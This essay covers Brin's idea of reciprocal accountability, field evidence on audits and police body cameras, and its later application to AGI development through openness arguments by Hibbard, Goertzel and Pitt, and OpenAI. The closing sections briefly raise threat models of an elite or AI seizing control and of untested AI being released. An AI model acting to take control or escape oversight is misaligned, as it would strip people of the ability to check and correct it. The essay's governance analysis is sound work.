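# Reciprocal accountability as a safeguard for AGI: watching AI builders and having AIs check one another

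## Brin's argument that everyone should be able to watch the powerful

Reciprocal accountability is an arrangement in which parties of comparable power can each detect, expose and penalise the others' misconduct. David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction writer, argued for it in the 1990s, when cameras and databases were becoming cheap enough to put almost anywhere. Most people who feared the new surveillance wanted laws or encryption to keep personal information away from governments and companies. Brin expected that to fail, and thought citizens should insist on being able to watch governments and companies in return. AI researchers, and later Brin himself, applied the argument to the people who build advanced AI and to the AIs themselves.

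*Wired* published an early version of Brin's argument as an article in December 1996. Brin (1998) expanded it into a book, *The Transparent Society*, which called for "reciprocal transparency", where those who watch others can also be watched.

### Two cities full of cameras

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the book's first chapter, Brin asks the reader to picture two cities ten or twenty years ahead. Both have a camera on every lamp post, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, the pictures go only to police headquarters. In the other, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch, and the police stations have cameras too, including one in the room where officers run the system. There, a woman walking late at night checks that nobody is waiting around the next corner, and an officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows procedure very carefully because she knows that strangers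 are watching.

Both cities have the same equipment and differ only in who has access to it. Brin concedes that readers may dislike both, and that he would find it hard to get used to either. But he argues that a city without cameras is not an option. Britain already had more than 300,000 cameras. Disguised cameras of the kind parents bought to check on babysitters had fallen in price from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997.

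He also reports that crime fell to one seventieth of its earlier level in and near the areas that sixty cameras covered in the English town of King's Lynn. The figure is weak evidence because it compares crime before and after the cameras without comparing King's Lynn to a similar town that had none. The cameras also sent their images only to the police, so the figure is evidence about the police-only city. It does help explain why voters would welcome the cameras, and so why Brin thought them unstoppable.

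Brin's argument leaves room for privacy, and homes remain off limits in his open city. Brin (1996) described privacy as a benefit of freedom, and accountability as freedom's basis, in *Re: Brin on Privacy*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. On this view, citizens who can hold the powerful to account will be able to demand some privacy, but without that ability they may lose whatever privacy they have whenever someone stronger decides to look.

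### Why secrecy laws would blind the wrong people

Brin's case against privacy laws starts from the claim that not everyone will obey them. If hidden cameras are banned, he expects the rich, the police and the technically skilled to keep using them. The cameras will also keep getting smaller and harder to find. He borrows the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the chief effect of privacy laws is to "make the bugs smaller". Ordinary people mostly comply, so they lose their own ability to watch. They may not even know that they are still being watched. In the city where only the police can use the cameras, officials could falsely announce that they had taken the cameras down, and people would believe them.

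Brin gives a small commercial example in a short 1998 statement of his argument in *Akademos*. American law barred credit companies from holding bankruptcy records for more than seven years, so the companies sent the old records to data havens abroad.

The same essay contains what is probably Brin's best argument, that people can check their own knowledge much more easily than they can confirm another person's ignorance. If the law gives a citizen the right to read her police file, she can test that right by asking for the file. If the law instead forbids the police to keep a file on her, she would have to search their records to check that they comply, and a regime of secrecy denies her that access.

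This asymmetry is real, but it doesn't fully support Brin's argument. A citizen who can confirm that the camera in the control room works still can't confirm that there is no second control room. An elite strong enough to evade a privacy law may also be strong enough to evade a disclosure law, in which case openness would expose citizens while the elite stayed partly hidden. Brin would have to reply that hiding gets harder as more people look, which is plausible for a police station but less so for an organisation that can choose whom it lets in.

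The economist Robin Hanson found a different weakness while the book was still in draft. Brin had told the Extropians that if one ranked free societies, the ranking would match how well people could hold their leaders accountable, while personal secrecy varied "almost at right angles to freedom". Hanson (1996), in a reply under the heading *Re: Brin on Privacy*, answered that if secrecy really varies independently of freedom, then more secrecy is no threat to it. Brin could reply that only the secrecy of the powerful is harmful, but Hanson went on to ask why society should not then draw a line, exposing leaders of every kind to public view and leaving everyone else alone.

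In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) objected that forced openness is good when applied to governments but bad when applied to laypeople, because the two differ in power. Brin's later reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argues that someone must decide who counts as a dangerous elite, and that elites will control that decision and exploit every exception.

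Brin allows some exceptions. He thinks shelters for battered wives should keep their addresses secret and psychiatric records should be strongly protected. He proposes judging secrecy by how much harm the information could plausibly do if it got out, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to conceal it.

### The matrix of tools

The book's third chapter sorts the tools of the information age into four categories, based on what they do for the person judging them. A tool can reveal or conceal, and it can affect my view of others or their view of me.

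| | Tools that reveal | Tools that conceal |
|---|---|---|
| **My view of others** | Help me see what others are doing | Keep me from seeing what others are doing |
| **Others' view of me** | Help others see what I am doing | Keep others from seeing what I am doing |

People like the top left and bottom right boxes and resent the other two. As Brin puts it, they covet the power to see others while controlling who can see them. But the same tool falls into different boxes for different people. Encryption that hides my letters from you is, for you, a tool that keeps you from seeing what I am doing. Not everyone can have both powers, because letting everyone hide limits what everyone can see, and letting everyone see leaves everyone exposed. Brin prefers the left-hand column for everyone, including himself.

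The first chapter gives examples of the same people favoring disclosure in one case and secrecy in another. In the 1990s the FBI wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages, and civil liberties groups wanted to block that access. When a citizen files a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the citizen demands disclosure and officials resist, citing national security or sometimes privacy. Brin saw little sign that either side noticed the inconsistency.

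The book later has another four-way table, showing who holds surveillance technology, which the economist Arnold Kling adapted in a 2013 essay for Econlib. If both government and citizens have the technology, the result is a transparent society. If only the government has it, the result is oppression, and if only citizens have it, the result is unstable government. If nobody has it, the result is a "privacy utopia", which Brin thinks is unreachable because suppressing other people's surveillance would itself require surveillance. Many libertarians would choose the option in which only citizens have the technology. Brin warns them that governments as weak or blind as Russia's in 1917 or Germany's in 1933 gave way to dictators.

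### Why rivals find the errors

Besides preventing abuse, Brin wants the powerful watched because they can't see their own mistakes. He calls criticism the only known cure for error, and observes that people hate to hear it, leaders most of all. Past rulers who suppressed criticism stayed in power for a while but made serious mistakes.

Brin writes that few people are mature enough to hold themselves accountable, but that in an open society adversaries will "eagerly pounce on each others' errors". The remedy therefore does not require anyone to become wiser. A scientist may overlook the flaw in her own experiment, but she has a competitor who would be delighted to find it. This works even if the competitor's motive is vanity or money, as long as the competitor can see the experiment and is free to speak.

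Brin, in *Disputation Arenas*, a law journal article from 2000, describes four institutions that put this to use. He calls them accountability arenas:

- In science, a theory earns respect by surviving other people's attempts to demolish it.
- In markets, firms offer rival products, and buyers desert the worse ones.
- In courts, each side attacks the other's case under rules that neither side controls, and over time the law itself improves.
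- In democracies, parties compete to expose each other's failures, and voters can replace one policy with another.

Participants in each arena pursue selfish goals, and generations of people have adjusted the rules to make cheating harder. Brin claims the arenas are robust, meaning they keep working when individuals are incompetent or dishonest. He does not claim they are fair or efficient, since a good theory or product may lose many times before it wins.

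Each arena also has two phases, and the first needs secrecy. Scientists retreat to laboratories, lawyers talk to clients in confidence, parties plan campaigns and companies develop products. Rivals must then face each other in a public test, such as a conference, a trial, an election or the market. Brin compares this to evolution, in which populations diverge while apart and compete when they meet again. He thought the internet of 2000 was superb at the first phase and hopeless at the second. Groups gathered behind passwords and grew more certain of themselves, and claims kept reappearing after someone had decisively refuted them. He wanted a fifth arena online, where opponents would have to answer one another. Reciprocal accountability therefore requires everyone to face a public test, but it doesn't require that everyone see everything at all times.

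Brin's claim that these arenas produced modern wealth and freedom is an interpretation of history, and his own examples complicate it. He notes that nearly every new nation in Latin America copied the checks and balances of the United States constitution early in the nineteenth century, and that none of them remained consistently free. He concludes that legal checks work only where people also have a deep habit of suspecting authority, which he credits to stories, songs and Hollywood films. If he is right, copying the rules into a new setting will not be enough without that habit.

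### Sousveillance

Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who built and wore his own cameras, had a related idea. "Surveillance" is French for watching from above. Mann changed the prefix to coin "sousveillance", watching from below, for when people record those in authority over them. *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024) gives police searches and medical consultations as situations where sousveillance could make power more equal, and extends the term to gig workers who collect data on the clients and platforms they work for.

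Sousveillance and Brin's reciprocal transparency overlap, but they are different proposals. In sousveillance, people with less power use their own cameras to watch those with more. A driver can film a traffic stop without anyone's permission, as long as nobody takes her phone, but she sees only what happens in front of her. Brin wanted her to have access to the authorities' own cameras and records, which would show her far more but which the authorities would have to concede. He also accepted that others could watch her. In *Privacy in a Transparent Society*, the philosopher G. Randolph Mayes distinguishes the unidirectional transparency that repressive governments require from transparency in all directions. Sousveillance on its own is also unidirectional, though in the opposite direction, and it produces two-way visibility only when combined with the surveillance that already exists.

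Brin was uneasy about Mann's version at first. The journalist Declan McCullagh (2005), in *David Brin on transparency, sousveillance and reciprocal accountability*, published an email in which Brin called it a radical form of reciprocal transparency that went beyond what he had in mind. "Kind of creeps me out," Brin wrote, but he added that even such a world would be better than one where everybody is blind.

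### Seen, understood, acted on

Being able to watch the powerful stops an abuse only if people see the abuse, understand what it is and who committed it, and act on that knowledge in a way that hurts the abuser. Hanson had made a similar point in 1996, when he wrote that accountability depends on the ability to watch leaders, but also on how often they face election, how severe the punishments are and how easily people can tell who was responsible for a policy.

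Brin's cameras would let people see what happened, but understanding it is harder, and attentive viewers can disagree about what the same footage shows. Robert Wilfred Franson's (2001) review of Brin's book, also titled *The Transparent Society*, inadvertently gives an example. Franson thinks the Zapruder film, the amateur footage of President Kennedy's assassination, plainly contradicts the official report and points to a conspiracy. He complains that Brin, who discusses the same film, sees no such thing.

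Even when everyone understands what the powerful are doing, the watchers may not care enough to act. Peter McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, points to politicians who grant import quotas to sugar producers in return for campaign contributions. This continues despite publicity because each person it harms loses too little to change their vote. Watchers may also care desperately but have no power. Franson imagines cameras in the Treblinka death camp in 1942, with screens in the Warsaw Ghetto. He thinks the people in the ghetto would "rather have had weapons than cameras". They would have seen exactly what awaited them, but they had almost no weapons, and Allied forces were too far away to help.

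People may also have unequal power to act on what they see. Brin expected that a transparent society would reveal everyone to be breaking some law, and that this shared guilt would protect people from prosecution. Christine Peterson, then head of the Foresight Institute, which studies emerging technologies, reviewed the book for Reason in *Nowhere to Hide?* She found this argument unconvincing for the present because officials enforce laws unevenly. If everyone is visibly guilty, the officials who choose whom to prosecute gain power.

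### When watching deters

*Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping for the oversight of AI, separates two ways in which accountability changes behaviour. Overseers can step in after they have analysed the records. People can also adjust their conduct beforehand, because they know that someone may analyse those records later. Brin's careful police officer is an example of the second, which is deterrence, and a simple condition describes when it should work. A person who weighs costs against benefits will refrain from an abuse if

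chance of a penalty × loss from the penalty > gain from the abuse.

The chance of a penalty is the chance that someone sees the abuse, times the chance that people then understand it, times the chance that anyone then acts.

In an example with invented numbers, an official is on camera nearly all the time, and the chance of being seen is 0.9. The chance that viewers then understand what they see is 0.5, and the chance that a court, an employer or the voters then act on it is 0.4. The chance of a penalty is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, the penalty must be more than about 5.56 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.18). For a $10,000 bribe, the official would have to stand to lose more than about $55,600.

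With the same numbers, doubling the chance of action would help more than making detection certain. Adding enough cameras to make detection certain would raise the product only to 0.20, and the penalty would still have to exceed five times the gain. Doubling the chance of action to 0.8 would raise the product to 0.36, so a penalty of about 2.8 times the gain would be enough. If any of the chances is zero, as the chance of action was at Treblinka, no penalty deters anyone, however severe.

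Brin's favourite analogy is a restaurant, where he observes that diners rarely stare at one another because a voyeur who gets caught is more embarrassed than the person with asparagus in his teeth. If there were paper screens between the tables, people could peep through holes with little fear of discovery. The analogy works because the gain from staring is tiny, everyone present knows what staring is, and it is easy to glare back. An official who stands to gain a fortune or a permanent hold on power is much harder to deter, because penalties can only be so severe and a large enough gain may include the ability to escape them.

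The condition applies only to deliberate abuse. A leader who sincerely believes in a disastrous plan expects no penalty and is not trying to get away with anything. The other half of Brin's argument helps in that case, because it relies on a rival who can see the plan and has a reason to attack it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed to act reliably for human benefit. In *Third Millennium Problem-Solving*, a set of slides, Brin (2008) listed AI going wrong among the dangers that wider criticism by amateurs and sceptics might catch. This was well before he proposed that AIs police one another. People who worried about AGI took up the argument because a small group could build such a system in private and sincerely but wrongly believe it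 was Friendly, with no rival in a position to notice.

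## The objection from unequal power, and the evidence on watching officials

Brin wrote his argument about police officers and governments, and Schneier, its best-known critic, used the same setting to attack it. In a 2008 essay for *Wired*, Schneier argues that citizens would not be protected even if they could watch the government as closely as it watches them. In his example, a police officer who stops you and demands identification can use your name to search police databases, open a record on you or put you on a secret watch list. You can ask for the officer's identification in return, but you can do little with it, so the officer gains far more than you do from the same disclosure.

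Schneier compares a person's existing power to an exponent on the value of any new information they receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a citizen with a power of 1 and an officer with a power of 3 swap equally revealing facts, each with a base value of 10. The citizen gains 10¹ = 10 and the officer gains 10³ = 1,000, so the officer's lead grows by 990. The formula is only a metaphor, since nobody has measured such an exponent, but the idea is plausible because information is more useful to someone who can do more with it.

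Schneier still wants cameras on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He cites the case of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. Without the recording, it would have been a murder suspect's word against a detective's. But the recording helped only because Crespo had a lawyer and a court to take it to.

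### Brin's reply

Brin answered that the advantage of the powerful is the problem that markets, science and democracy arose to solve. He suggested replacing "information" with "secrets" in Schneier's sentence about exponents, since the powerful also gain more from secrets than other people do. That is true, but it is a reason to take secrets away from officials, which Schneier already favoured, and it doesn't show that ordinary people should give up theirs.

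Brin's better answer is that people can pool their influence by joining campaigning organisations, and so "increase their common 'Schneier exponent'". One driver can do little with an officer's badge number, but an organisation that collects thousands of them may find a pattern and take it to court. This depends on such a group existing and caring about the case, and it doesn't help the driver much at the time.

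Brin also recommends setting elites against one another: unions against management, regulators against moguls, tort lawyers against large corporations. This is his strongest answer to the objection, but it concedes that the officer is restrained more by another institution of comparable power than by the citizen's ability to watch the officer equally. That is reciprocal accountability, and it can work without citizens becoming as visible as officials. Brin's own evidence fits this reading, since he claims that judges threw out every case in which police arrested someone for recording them. He gives no figures, but if he is right, the judges restrained the police.

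A reader called Karellen made a more practical reply when Schneier reposted the essay on his blog as *Privacy and Power*. Karellen wrote that in Brin's society you could look up every search the officer had run, challenge a false record and see whether the officer regularly abused the database. Another reader objected that officers could keep a secret list on paper. Karellen answered that a paper list can't grow very long or reach many people, so stopping abuse on computers would still be a gain. This is a fair answer to Schneier's example if somebody acts on what the citizen finds.

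The dispute is therefore partly factual. Researchers have tested human officials under both public watching, where anyone may look, and watching backed by sanctions, where the watcher or someone the watcher reports to can punish the official.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007) compared the two directly in *Monitoring Corruption*. He worked with 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's normal annual budget.

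Before construction began, Olken randomly chose areas where every village in the study was told that government auditors were certain to check its project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, he assigned a third of the villages to receive 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explain their spending. Anyone may attend these meetings, but Javanese villagers think it rude to come without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Another third received invitations with anonymous comment forms attached, and a member of the research team read a summary of the comments aloud at each meeting.

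Olken estimated theft by comparing what each village reported spending with what its road appeared to have cost. Engineers dug ten core samples in every road, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears without corruption. The table gives the share of reported spending that was missing, first in villages without each measure and then in villages with it.

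| Measure | Road overall | Unskilled labour | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% → 19.2% | 31.2% → 23.1% | 24.0% → 16.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% → 23.0% | 36.9% → 18.0% | 20.9% → 22.1% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% | 36.9% → 26.7% | 20.9% → 18.0% |

Olken concludes that audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or 30% of the level in unaudited villages. The estimate is somewhat uncertain, since one analysis of the road alone gives a fall of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The two community measures had smaller overall effects, which he could not distinguish from zero.

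The invitations raised the number of ordinary villagers at a typical meeting from 16 to 29, and corruption came up more often. But only about 3% of meetings ended in a serious response, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier.

The exception was wages, where the invitations cut the missing share by about half. Olken thinks villagers had more incentive to complain about stolen wages. Officials often billed the project for work that villagers had done for free, and a labourer who discovered this could demand the money for himself. A thicker layer of gravel benefits the whole village, so each villager can leave the complaining to someone else. Easier detection doesn't explain the difference, since villagers' suspicions of corruption were barely related to wage theft.

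Missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools handed out the comment forms, although some of these estimates were not statistically significant. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out, and the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads had steered the forms towards people who supported the project.

The audits also had a weakness, which is why almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors reported some problem in 90% of villages, but most problems were procedural, such as absent receipts, and almost none would have supported a prosecution. In terms of the deterrence condition, certain inspection still left punishment far from certain. Officials mainly had to fear the auditors reading out the findings at an open village meeting. The audits worked best when the public could act on them.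 Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that missing spending in audited villages fell to about 6%.

Officials also adapted to the audits, which didn't check who was hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Some of them may have been hired because they were reliable workers, but Olken found some signs that the jobs were a substitute for theft.

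### Mayors in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days. It posted summaries of their findings online, gave them to the media, and sent the full reports to prosecutors. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. They compared mayors audited before the election with mayors with similar levels of corruption who were audited afterwards, too late to inform voters.

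On average, an audit before the election made little difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But that chance was seven percentage points lower where auditors had found two violations linked to corruption, and almost fourteen points lower where they had found three. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished mayors who were more corrupt than that.

The effect was stronger in towns with local radio. In towns with one station, two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by eleven points. If the auditors found no corruption in a town with local radio, the mayor's chance rose by seventeen points. The lottery didn't decide which towns had radio stations, so some other feature of those towns could explain the difference, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for education, population and political competition. It suggests that posting a report online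 accomplishes little unless someone tells voters about it.

Researchers have also studied whether audits make later officials more honest, which is a separate question from whether voters remove a corrupt mayor. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. Their data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary of the research by IDP, a Brazilian college.

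Avis and colleagues attribute most of the 8% to officials' fear of costs other than losing votes. That attribution depends on a model of how politicians behave, so it is less certain than the 8% itself. Voters did punish the mayors whom auditors exposed, but the threat of legal and other penalties probably did more to deter later mayors. The fall was much smaller than in Java, perhaps because the officials in Olken's study knew they would be audited, while the Brazilian mayors knew only about past audits.

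### Police officers with cameras

Body cameras are the closest real test of whether police officers are as careful on camera as Brin imagined. In the first randomised trial, in Rialto, California, in 2012, use of force fell by about half and complaints by about 90% (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021, *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*).

Later results were less impressive. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, followed 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, for at least seven months, with cameras randomly assigned to 1,189 of them. Compared with officers without cameras, those with cameras had 74 more reported uses of force per 1,000 officers per year (standard error 87) and 57 more complaints (standard error 41). Neither difference was statistically significant.

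The officers did use the cameras. Yokum and colleagues found no effect at night either, when fewer bystanders are filming, which counts against the idea that Washington already had so many other cameras that these added nothing. Officers without cameras often answered calls alongside officers who had them, which could have hidden a benefit, but use of force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived. The officers may have stopped noticing the cameras.

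Another possible explanation, which the trial didn't test, is that officers may have guessed that nobody would watch most of the videos, so most couldn't lead to punishment. Each officer with a camera uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging over 11 minutes, which comes to roughly 145,000 hours a year for 1,189 officers. Passers-by also couldn't view an officer's camera, as they could in Brin's open city. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that recording alone changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about a city where anyone can watch.

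*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies. Complaints against officers fell by 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 30.0% fall to a 0.7% fall. The review could not establish whether officers behaved better or people just complained less. Use of force fell by 6.8%, but the interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Some evidence suggested that cameras did more good where officers had little choice about when to switch them on.

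A newer review does little to clarify the evidence. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies of American police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Use of force fell by 11% and complaints by 18%, but neither result was statistically significant, and the figures cover training and other reforms as well as cameras.

Cameras did make a difference in Chicago at a later stage, when complaints were investigated. Between 2000 and mid-2015, investigators there upheld only 2.1% of nearly 112,000 complaints against the police. The department then introduced cameras district by district, which let Çubukçu and colleagues compare districts that had them with districts still waiting. With cameras, investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more. Route Fifty's *The concrete effects of body cameras on police accountability*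 (2021) gives the researchers' estimate of a 64% increase in disciplinary action after an investigation. Before the cameras, investigators had dismissed 53% of complaints from Black people and 38% of those from white people, a gap that faded after the cameras were introduced.

Chicago's complaints office is separate from the police department and has a right to immediate access to the footage, which may matter a great deal. Çubukçu and colleagues cite reporting from New York that the share of complaints upheld doubled when civilian investigators had footage, and that the police had sometimes withheld it despite a legal duty to cooperate. The Washington trial also tracked how complaints ended and found no clear change, so cameras don't produce this benefit everywhere. The Chicago study measured rulings on complaints, so it doesn't show whether officers behaved better on the street.

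### Watching by everyone and watching by someone who can punish

Of these studies, only Olken's experiment compared public watching with official watching, and the auditors did better. The comparison is a little unfair to Brin, because every village already held open meetings and the invitations only made them larger. The auditors also had the right to examine the financial records, which Brin would have opened to everyone.

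However, open records would not have solved the incentive problem, because auditors are paid to look, while a villager who speaks up may make an enemy of the village head. Public monitoring worked best when people were defending their own wages, or when the officials being watched didn't control who could comment.

But the auditors also depended on the public. They were better at establishing what had happened, but they had little power to punish anyone, so villagers, voters and courts imposed the penalties. This supports Brin's advice to set institutions against one another more than it supports his hope that general visibility will be enough. It also gives some support to Schneier's objection, since no villager in Java had to open his own accounts to inspection for the audits to work.

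Body cameras come closer to testing Schneier's claim about citizens, because they film the public. Lum and colleagues report that officers who like the cameras do so mostly because the footage protects them against complaints. The same recording can help either the officer or the person complaining, and the evidence from Chicago and New York suggests that much depends on who is entitled to see it.

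Giving auditors more power also makes them more worth bribing. Olken compared the auditors' scores with those his own engineers had given the same roads. The scores agreed, so he concluded that the auditors were not completely corrupt. He warned that villages might learn to bribe auditors over the years, and suggested rotating them. Brazil hired its auditors by competitive examination, paid them well, and invited journalists and political parties to watch the lottery that decided where the auditors went.

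## The case for opening AGI projects to public view

The village heads, mayors and police officers in these studies all worked for the public, and few people would dispute the public's right to ask what they are doing. AI builders mostly work for private organisations, but Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in the 2000s that they too owe the public an account of their work.

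In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) worried first about power rather than secrecy, and called intelligence the ultimate source of power in the world. One danger he listed was that machines would rule "for themselves or more likely for a human elite". He wanted a public movement to demand regulation, because he thought democratic governments follow voters on issues that voters care about and lobbyists on the rest.

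Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, explained how such an elite might become impossible to remove. Some people already own nearly a million times as much as the average person. He expected that if they could buy intelligence in proportion to their wealth and live indefinitely, they would eventually own and rule the world. Intelligent weapons would also let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. The chance of anyone acting on an abuse, which the deterrence condition depends on, would then be close to zero, however visible the abuse was. Watching AI builders would therefore have to start before they had such systems.

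### AI designers as humanity's agents

Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, a workshop paper from the same year, does not cite Brin, but he reaches a similar remedy through an argument about corruption:

1. Modern societies depend on specialists, who often act as agents for other people. Legislators act for voters, and executives act for shareholders.
2. An agent may serve his own interests at the expense of the people he represents. An essential tool against this is transparency, which means letting those people know the agent's decisions and circumstances.
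3. Superhuman AI will affect humanity more than any earlier technology. Its designers, and the people who control the money, therefore represent everyone's interests "whether they like it or not".
4. The law doesn't recognise this, so they may feel no duty to anyone else. Even if they do feel one, the stakes are so high that the temptation will be intense.

Hibbard concludes that law and public opinion must come to treat AI designers as humanity's agents. Preventing corruption will then require transparency, including an open-source design, which anyone can study.

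The third step is more of a proposal than a finding. A chemical company can endanger a whole town without becoming the town's agent, and the usual response is to regulate it. Hibbard partly concedes this when he says the law would have to change. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly, because his definition of transparency covers an agent's decisions and circumstances, and source code reveals only some of those. Shareholders can catch a dishonest executive without learning the company's trade secrets, and someone who has read all of an AI's code may still not know what its owners plan to do with it.

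Hibbard also wanted the design itself published so that others could find errors in it. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly as it improved itself. Hibbard doubted that anyone could, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and the AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve there. Hibbard thought the next best safeguard was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Publication would help even if there were a proof, because mathematicians often make mistakes that others find only after the work is published.

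Hibbard was particularly suspicious of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Its leader had expressed contempt for politics, yet believed that AI would be disastrous unless its builders obeyed strict constraints. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments did not, and whether the institute meant to build an AI that took control of the world before anyone could react.

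His evidence that openness works came from his own career. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he describes as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and none of the problems he had feared occurred. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It is also weak evidence about AI, because a visualisation program is of little use to anyone who wants to do harm.

Hibbard also answers the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details most people are glad to keep secret. He points out that weapons only destroy, so the elites who control them lose wealth and legitimacy by using them, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would gain wealth and power. This is a good reason to distrust secrecy in AI, although it doesn't make a dangerous design safer to publish.

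### What goes wrong in closed groups

Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog, and Pitt made a more cautious case in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). They say that their preference for open development is based on intuition and that a rigorous comparison with closed development is impossible. Their argument starts from a distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints".

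Their practical argument rests on the open-source programming saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. In their experience, closed software projects rarely get as much criticism as public ones. Secrecy also keeps outside theorists from finding flaws in a particular design, and criticism of Friendly AI in the abstract is no substitute. This is Brin's argument that rivals catch each other's errors, and it depends on people actually examining the projects.

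Goertzel and Pitt add that a closed group may not stay under the control of well-meaning people. Someone may subvert its leaders, outsiders may seize the project by force, or a member may defect for money or power or after a quarrel. They don't trust any group's claim to be immune to these risks. But secrecy can still delay the spread of the work, even if it eventually leaks, and publication removes that delay.

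Goertzel and Pitt also take seriously the risk that terrorists would copy an open project and build something destructive. They observe that a lot of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because few of their members can turn published science into working technology. They admit that nobody knows how far this protection extends. It would presumably weaken if AI could do the engineering for these groups. They conclude that neither open nor closed development is a panacea, and their nine proposals include a community of AGIs that would support one another's good behaviour.

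In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin thinks that the most worrying AI projects may be the secret ones. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares faster than any person could. He claims, without giving figures, that Wall Street firms have spent more on this kind of AI research than all the top universities combined. The firms work in complete secrecy, so no outside scientist reviews the programs, and Brin calls the values designed into them predatory and "amoral (at-best)". His suggestion that such a system might unexpectedly become a general intelligence is speculation, but the lack of outside criticism is a problem even if the programs never become any smarter.

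Steve Mann's idea of watching from below also came to include machines. MESH Cities' *Sousveillant Cities and Media* asks whether people have a right to record and understand machines, as well as a right to record the police. It connects this question with a 2013 paper on "veillance" by Mann and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. A right to understand the machines that watch people would involve AI builders only indirectly, since they may be the only ones able to explain how a machine works.

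### OpenAI's answer in 2015

In December 2015 a group of technology entrepreneurs and researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be an extension of individual human wills. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", and the laboratory would share any patents with the world. Brin wrote that he wholly approved.

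OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Scott Alexander quotes at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

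Hibbard wanted everyone to be able to see what AI builders were doing, while Musk and Altman wanted everyone to have AI. Someone who abused it would then face other people with similar power, even if no one had exposed the abuse beforehand. Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, but that people who adapted it would not have to share their changes. A company could therefore take the public design, improve it in secret and get ahead of its competitors.

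The written commitments were also weaker than Altman's remarks. OpenAI's statement encouraged researchers to publish but did not promise to publish everything, and it gave outsiders no view of the laboratory's own decisions. Its wording is also in some doubt. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy of the statement now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

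### Alexander's objection and Hibbard's defence

Alexander's essay appeared on Slate Star Codex within a week of the launch. It opens with a fable in which elites in the 1920s, worried that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, invent one that anyone can make from Model T parts and send instructions to every household. Because a bomb made slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, both hemispheres are gone within a week.

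He then replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair. But if Dr. Good publishes the work before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first used.

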